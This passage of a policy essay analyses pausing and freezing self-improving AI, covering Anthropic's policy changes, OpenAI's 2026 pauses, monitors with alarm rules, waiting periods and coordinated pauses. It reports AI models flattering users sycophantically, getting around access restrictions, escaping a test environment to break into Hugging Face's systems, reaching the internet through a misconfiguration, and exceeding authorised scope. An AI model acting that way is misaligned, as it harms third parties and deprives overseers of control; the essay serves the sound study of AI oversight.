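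Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026. It now promises to delay development only in certain situations, for instance if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. Anthropic has also said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

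An external review is required when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot judge the report's conclusions. Read literally, this requirement applies to individual models, so a finding about the company's rate of progress does not trigger it.

Some measures that Anthropic plans for this threshold would be useful in a freeze. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI systems search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its published principles for Claude. Evaluators of a frozen system would need this kind of record of changes. The policy also recommends that developers at this stage consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

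### When a new version is worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI's tests had not caught the regression, and the company began to roll the update back three days after the release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the results it had.

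A regression trigger would probably have let this update through, because OpenAI's measures did not show it to be worse than the old version. A rule could treat the testers' unease, which was the only warning, as grounds for a further check. That check would have taken a few days and been far less disruptive than a public rollback. The damage was also unusually easy to see, because many of the model's millions of users complained. Nobody would notice as quickly if the billing agent began to skip approvals.

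Current frameworks compare versions mostly to save work or to report changes afterwards. If OpenAI judges a model similarly safe or safer under the EU Code, it does not have to update its report. A bad result in the same comparison does not by itself halt anything. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It also commits to keeping its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them, or to tracking and reporting deviations, usually in a later report. If a safeguard weakened in the week after a report, the public might therefore learn of it three to six months later.

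OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a measurement that would suit a real regression trigger. During training and before deployment, OpenAI tests a model's monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its reasoning that it is about to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted violations by one version and 70% by the next. Even if the new version behaves no worse, three times as many violations would go unseen, and a developer could reasonably stop work on that evidence alone.

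### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses show how triggers work in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not covered, including getting around its access restrictions. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

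OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows an entire session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

This resembles a small freeze, except that the user who lifts the pause is also waiting for the result, and so has a strong incentive to call the alarm false. The pause also covers only one session, so it does not send the model back for testing. It can catch a bad sequence of actions, but somebody still has to notice if the same model needs pausing repeatedly.

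Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

That is reasonable evidence for a limited restart, though it has weak points. The model did not always repeat its old behaviour in a replay, the tests covered failures OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI itself judged how severe the misses were. The company has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often, and says this did not weaken it.

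OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, although training reduced the problem. A model could likewise forget a freeze rule that exists only as an instruction at the start of a session, which is another reason to keep the rule outside the model.

OpenAI imposed wider restrictions after a separate incident in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. It then reviewed each kind of work separately, letting some resume under the new controls and requiring changes to the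 rest.

A capability threshold triggered the next stop. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks in its upcoming model Astra. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it had proof, as the freeze rule would also require. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

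On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

The company also described a new rule for alarms. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

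This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In the earlier detection example, about 9 in 100 alarms were real. Suppose the staff can clear 80 of the 91 false ones within half an hour and never clear a real one by mistake. They then pause work 20 times, and 9 of those pauses (45%) are justified. If they had to prove that an alarm was real before pausing, a breach that was hard to understand would continue while they investigated. An attacker or a misbehaving model also gains nothing by confusing the investigators, because unresolved doubt leads to a pause.

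The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to training it), although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The rule is also weaker than an automatic stop, since staff are only "expected" to pause, and the research team that helps to judge the alarm may want its run to finish.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test of the new system on recorded activity from the July incident. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff had taken another half hour to decide, a pause would still have come more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI built the system after the incident, so the test shows that it can catch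 a kind of failure its designers already knew about.

In September, an OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet during a training run. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

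The monitoring detected the breach quickly, but the containment had failed again, a month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition is hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on the company's confidence and includes no test that the safeguards have to pass.

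OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

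This is the most encouraging of these decisions for a freeze rule, because it concerned a model's behavior and came before any release. GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior counts as a regression only if GPT-6 Astra, the version already in use, had done better on the same tests. If GPT-6 Astra was no better, then GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a fixed standard that GPT-6 Astra might also have failed, and both versions would need the same scrutiny.

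By November, OpenAI had turned part of this experience into a routine. A model now moves from research to internal use to external release, and OpenAI must review the safety of both the model and its safeguards before each step. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers. The safety reviews are timed like external re-evaluations, but OpenAI conducts them itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may take part, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

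Only one of these stops, the 7 August pause in Astra work, clearly followed from a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Most of the others came after someone saw a model misbehave. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. This suggests that continuous monitoring will probably trigger more freezes of a self-modifying system than any list of dangerous capabilities will.

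### Who stopped the work

No model in these cases paused itself because it suspected that it had changed. Staff withdrew access to the long-running model, halted the training runs and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Where software acted automatically, as in the session pauses, the software was a monitor separate from the model doing the work.

OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment. This acted as a safeguard that nobody had to build, but it was gone in a later model that could keep trying for hours. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, so the earlier models were hardly stopping out of caution, nor were they checking themselves for drift. A developer who relied on a model to freeze itself would have to test for that behavior in every new version, because the training that makes a model better at finishing long tasks may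 also make it worse at stopping.

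## What freezing costs in capability and competitive position

In the freeze rule, $C$ stood for lost work, delayed improvements and the testers' time. A company with competitors also has to count the customers and the technical lead it may lose while its system is frozen. Both these costs and the harm that a freeze may prevent fall partly on the company and partly on other people. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will probably freeze its system too rarely.

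### Who pays for a freeze

The company loses the improvements the system would have made during the freeze. Suppose each week of updates increases the billing agent's savings by 200 dollars a week. A two-week freeze leaves the agent two weeks behind even after updates resume, so the company loses 400 dollars every week, or about 20,000 dollars over a year. The loss is smaller if the agent was running out of improvements anyway, because it then catches up.

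An interruption in service loses the company sales and delays its customers. If the agent stops paying refunds, customers wait for their money, though a tested fallback can keep the essential payments going.

Re-evaluation takes staff and computing power. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the scale, although METR was not re-testing a frozen model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, so its own funders bore that cost, while Anthropic contributed free use of its models and its researchers' time.

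When a customer leaves the frozen agent for a competitor's, the competitor gains most of what the company loses, so the overall loss is smaller than the company's. The switch may still be bad for everyone else if the competitor is less careful.

The public also loses out if a freeze slows progress that would have helped people. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, name new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour among the benefits at stake. They still want the government to prepare now for a possible slowdown.

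Some invented figures illustrate how far a company's interest can differ from everyone's. Suppose a freeze costs the company 10 million dollars, of which 6 million is business that goes to competitors. The freeze might prevent a loss of 100 million, of which the company would bear 20 million. The table gives the lowest chance of preventing the loss ($pr$ in the earlier rule) that would make a freeze worthwhile.

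| Whose costs and losses count | Cost of the freeze | Loss it may prevent | Freeze if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 4 million | 100 million | 4% |
| The company's | 10 million | 20 million | 50% |
| The company's, if its rivals freeze too | 4 million | 20 million | 20% |
| The company's, if rivals freeze and it is liable for all harm | 4 million | 100 million | 4% |

A joint freeze therefore corrects part of the problem, and legal liability corrects another part. The table makes the joint freeze look somewhat better than it is, because customers lose more when they cannot switch to a rival.

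### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic accepted some of these costs without a law or an agreement with its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described steps the company had already taken. The largest was to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks from its planned start in November. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

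The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period bars using a new frontier model only for research aimed at making future models more capable, so the model can still be used for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

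It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

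An earlier decision is probably better evidence of a real loss. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up a significant part of a several-month lead. A developer can limit such losses by planning for them. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that developers should plan other projects for computing power that a pause would leave idle, and avoid promising release dates.

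Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the blog also notes that the company's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so there is good reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something.

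### How much a waiting period slows the loop

A waiting period starts when training ends and needs no detector, so a model cannot avoid it by hiding its faults, and false alarms cause no delays. But harmless models wait as long as harmful ones. If one model in twenty is harmful, 19 of every 20 waiting periods delay a harmless model.

A wait also ends on a fixed date, even if the testers have not finished. An automatic restart like this would remove most of the effect of a freeze. If an agency could extend the wait, Amodei's proposed law would work much like a freeze for any model that worried the agency.

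The rule suits systems that change in large, separate steps, such as training runs with a clear end date, but the billing agent makes 100 updates a day. A company could group these into two-week batches of 1,400 and hold each batch for 14 days, but the average improvement would then reach customers three weeks late.

To see how a wait affects a loop in which each model helps build the next, let $T$ be the number of days it takes to build a generation and $W$ the wait. If all work on the next generation stops during the wait, each cycle takes $T + W$ days instead of $T$, and the loop runs at this fraction of its former speed:

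$$\frac{T}{T+W}$$

| Days to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 7 | 33% | 10% | 7% |

A fixed wait therefore sets a developer back only a little while each generation takes months, but a great deal once each takes days. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models become, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

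The real slowdown is smaller because research does not stop during the wait. Staff carry on with the previous model. If that model supports research at a fraction $s$ of the new model's pace, a wait of $W$ days loses only $(1-s)W$ days of progress, and the speed becomes

$$\frac{T}{T+(1-s)W}$$

With $T = 60$, $W = 14$ and $s = 0.8$, each generation loses 2.8 days and the loop runs at 96% of its former speed, compared with 81% in the table. The formula holds only if the older model cannot finish the next generation before the wait ends. If a generation normally takes 7 days, the older model can finish one in less than 9, well within the 14-day wait. The developer could then have several new models waiting at once, all built with the older model's help.

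Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar conclusion using a fuller model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They calculate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. In their calculation, the delays aren't longer because the best AI already in use is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on a forecast that nobody can yet check, but the mechanism is plausible.

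The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule, which would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months ago to assist with AI research. This would widen the gap between the new model and the one doing the research, and so lower $s$, because a model from nine months earlier is usually much weaker than the newest model's immediate predecessor.

### The case against stopping alone

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not. Its new promise depends on how far ahead the company is, presumably because a developer that stops while others continue loses its competitive position, and someone less careful may build the dangerous systems anyway.

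By June, Anthropic was arguing for an option to pause, but Fortune (2026) reported that this would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. In an open letter by employees of the leading companies, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the 1,224 signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow the whole frontier do not exist yet.

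A developer that holds back its new models has to expect competitors to release theirs in the meantime. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, and it says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases do not show how many customers Anthropic lost, if any.

A week's freeze gives up more progress when models are improving faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the result Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that number has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval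 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends heavily on method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and that it came to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mainly by assisting human researchers.

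Interviews and surveys suggested the same thing but are hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true across the company, Anthropic's models would probably be improving much more than twice as fast. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations.

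Taken at face value, the numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a waiting period would slow the loop. If AI explains 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic without that contribution would work at a pace of about 1.18, or 62% of its present one. The model before the newest one must be better than no extra help, so $s$ should be at least 0.62. A 14-day wait in a 60-day cycle would then leave the loop at 92% of its speed or more, and a 60-day wait at 72% or more. The estimate is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's, but it suggests that a short wait would only slightly slow even a company that relies heavily on AI.

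Stopping completely loses more progress. At double the earlier pace, a six-week halt loses what would once have been about twelve weeks of progress. The faster pace also gives safety researchers half as long to deal with each advance. Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. METR's finding therefore strengthens both the case for a pause and the case against pausing alone.

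### What a developer gets for the delay

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, it still leads when it restarts. But companies do not know exactly how large their leads are, because rivals do not release some of their best models. METR's report listed three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October.

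A developer can also lose its lead through theft. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment are ready. But Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes his warning that if a company builds a very powerful system and then delays using it, somebody may steal the system or the techniques behind it. A delay before pretraining carries less of this risk because the weights do not exist yet, so Anthropic's decision to use the time to work on security was sensible.

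A serious incident may also delay a company longer than a precaution would have, as OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in suggest. Suppose an incident would stop a developer's training for 26 weeks. Counting only the developer's own lost time, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than $6/26$, or 23 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks of work. A 14-day wait that loses 2.8 days of progress needs to lower the chance by only 1.5 points.

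Judged by the company's own schedule, the case is fairly strong for a short wait but doubtful for a long halt. The calculation for a long halt changes if it includes harm to everyone else or if rivals also stop.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Alaga and Schuett published in 2023, is the most detailed scheme for stopping together. It has five steps.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems.
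2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. A third party should probably oversee this work.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that caused the pause.

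All participating companies pause together, so the one that reports a problem does not fall behind the others for reporting it. But a fault in one company's model also stops work at companies whose models may be fine.

Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organise a pause among developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, or all hire the same auditor and agree to stop when it reports a failure. A law could also require the pause. The weakness of a contract is that a developer may decide to pay the penalty and keep working. They find the shared auditor especially promising because it could apply the same tests to everyone, and they recommend that the law eventually make pausing compulsory.

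Competition law is an obstacle to any agreement between the companies. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept a pause's benefit to the public as a defence. Developers could reduce the risk by making separate commitments, or by having the auditor relay test results so that competitors never discuss their plans. Alaga and Schuett say they are not antitrust experts and recommend getting legal advice. A law requiring the pause would presumably avoid most of the problem.

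Participants also need to know that the others have stopped, and that the model an auditor tested is the one a company uses. According to the paper, OpenAI's released version of GPT-4 differed from the version auditors had examined. An auditor could compare the two models' answers on a secret test or check a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. But a self-modifying system's hash changes whenever its weights do, and its scaffold can change without affecting the hash. The check would also have to cover prompts, memory and tools, and it would still not show which changes matter for safety.

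Hashes are more useful for proving when a waiting period began. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum writer annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file each version's hash with an auditor and then, for a fixed number of days, use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems with memory or long tasks take longer to find. A capability threshold would exempt many harmless models, and the auditor could release a specific version early in an emergency.

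The proposal lets developers continue training during the wait. According to annawang, stopping training would lead them to submit fewer versions for testing and let better algorithms pile up unused. Alaga and Schuett see the same danger in a general pause, because techniques developed on small models could cause a sudden jump in capability when large training runs resume. The hash would partly address Tech Trenches' complaint about unverifiable dates, but it cannot show that nobody used the model in secret.

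Competitors could also abuse a shared pause. A leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to hold back the companies behind it, and if there are several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since triggering a pause dishonestly would probably involve several teams.

A company can also use safety work as an excuse to continue development during a pause. Some safety methods make models more capable, so a company doing only safety work could still improve its models considerably. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic's exemption raises the same problem, because the company decides which research counts as safety. Limits on data and computing power would help during a pause, as would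 a cap on the capability gains that safety work may produce.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes putting much of this into law. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. His plan goes beyond *Coordinated Pausing* by including a delay that does not depend on a failed test. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they comply with the law. In terms of the earlier table, his plan would slow rivals too and leave the company with more of the loss.

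Any such law could narrow the American lead over China. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought Chinese developers were unlikely to catch up during a pause, because pauses would be short and export controls limited their supply of chips. Amodei now says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-day wait really delayed US companies by 126 days, and Chinese companies did not wait, the delay could use up a third to two thirds of a lead that size.

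Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to pause together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale, but argues that existing models could support years of economic growth. If that is right, the public would give up less in a joint pause than the lost progress suggests.

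### Capture and weakness

Some critics think such rules would protect the companies that ask for them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that rules for frontier developers would let companies with many lawyers write the terms and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who could switch it off. The blogger manton remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (June 2026) that a pause is convenient for a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors stood still.

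This last criticism fits a joint pause better than what Anthropic did in November, when it delayed its own training and left its rivals free to continue. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier also holds back the leader more than anyone else. Audits and risk reports are more likely to lead to capture, because a newcomer faces much the same fixed costs with far less money. Le Pogam's point about officials is strong. An agency that can extend a wait can also use that power against a company it dislikes, so the law should state in advance what evidence justifies an extension.

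Other critics find the measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during a 14-day wait for each generation, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

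In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait produces a delay of about four months. They compare this with Amodei's own aim of an extra year or two, which he had written could greatly reduce the risk. If each further day of waiting continued to add about two days of delay, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months.

The criticism is fair if the purpose is to postpone superintelligence. A wait can still help find faults before a new model shapes its successor, and for that purpose the test results matter more than the length of the delay. Fourteen days may be enough to find a fault that shows up in ordinary work, but probably not one that appears only after months of accumulated memory. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out.
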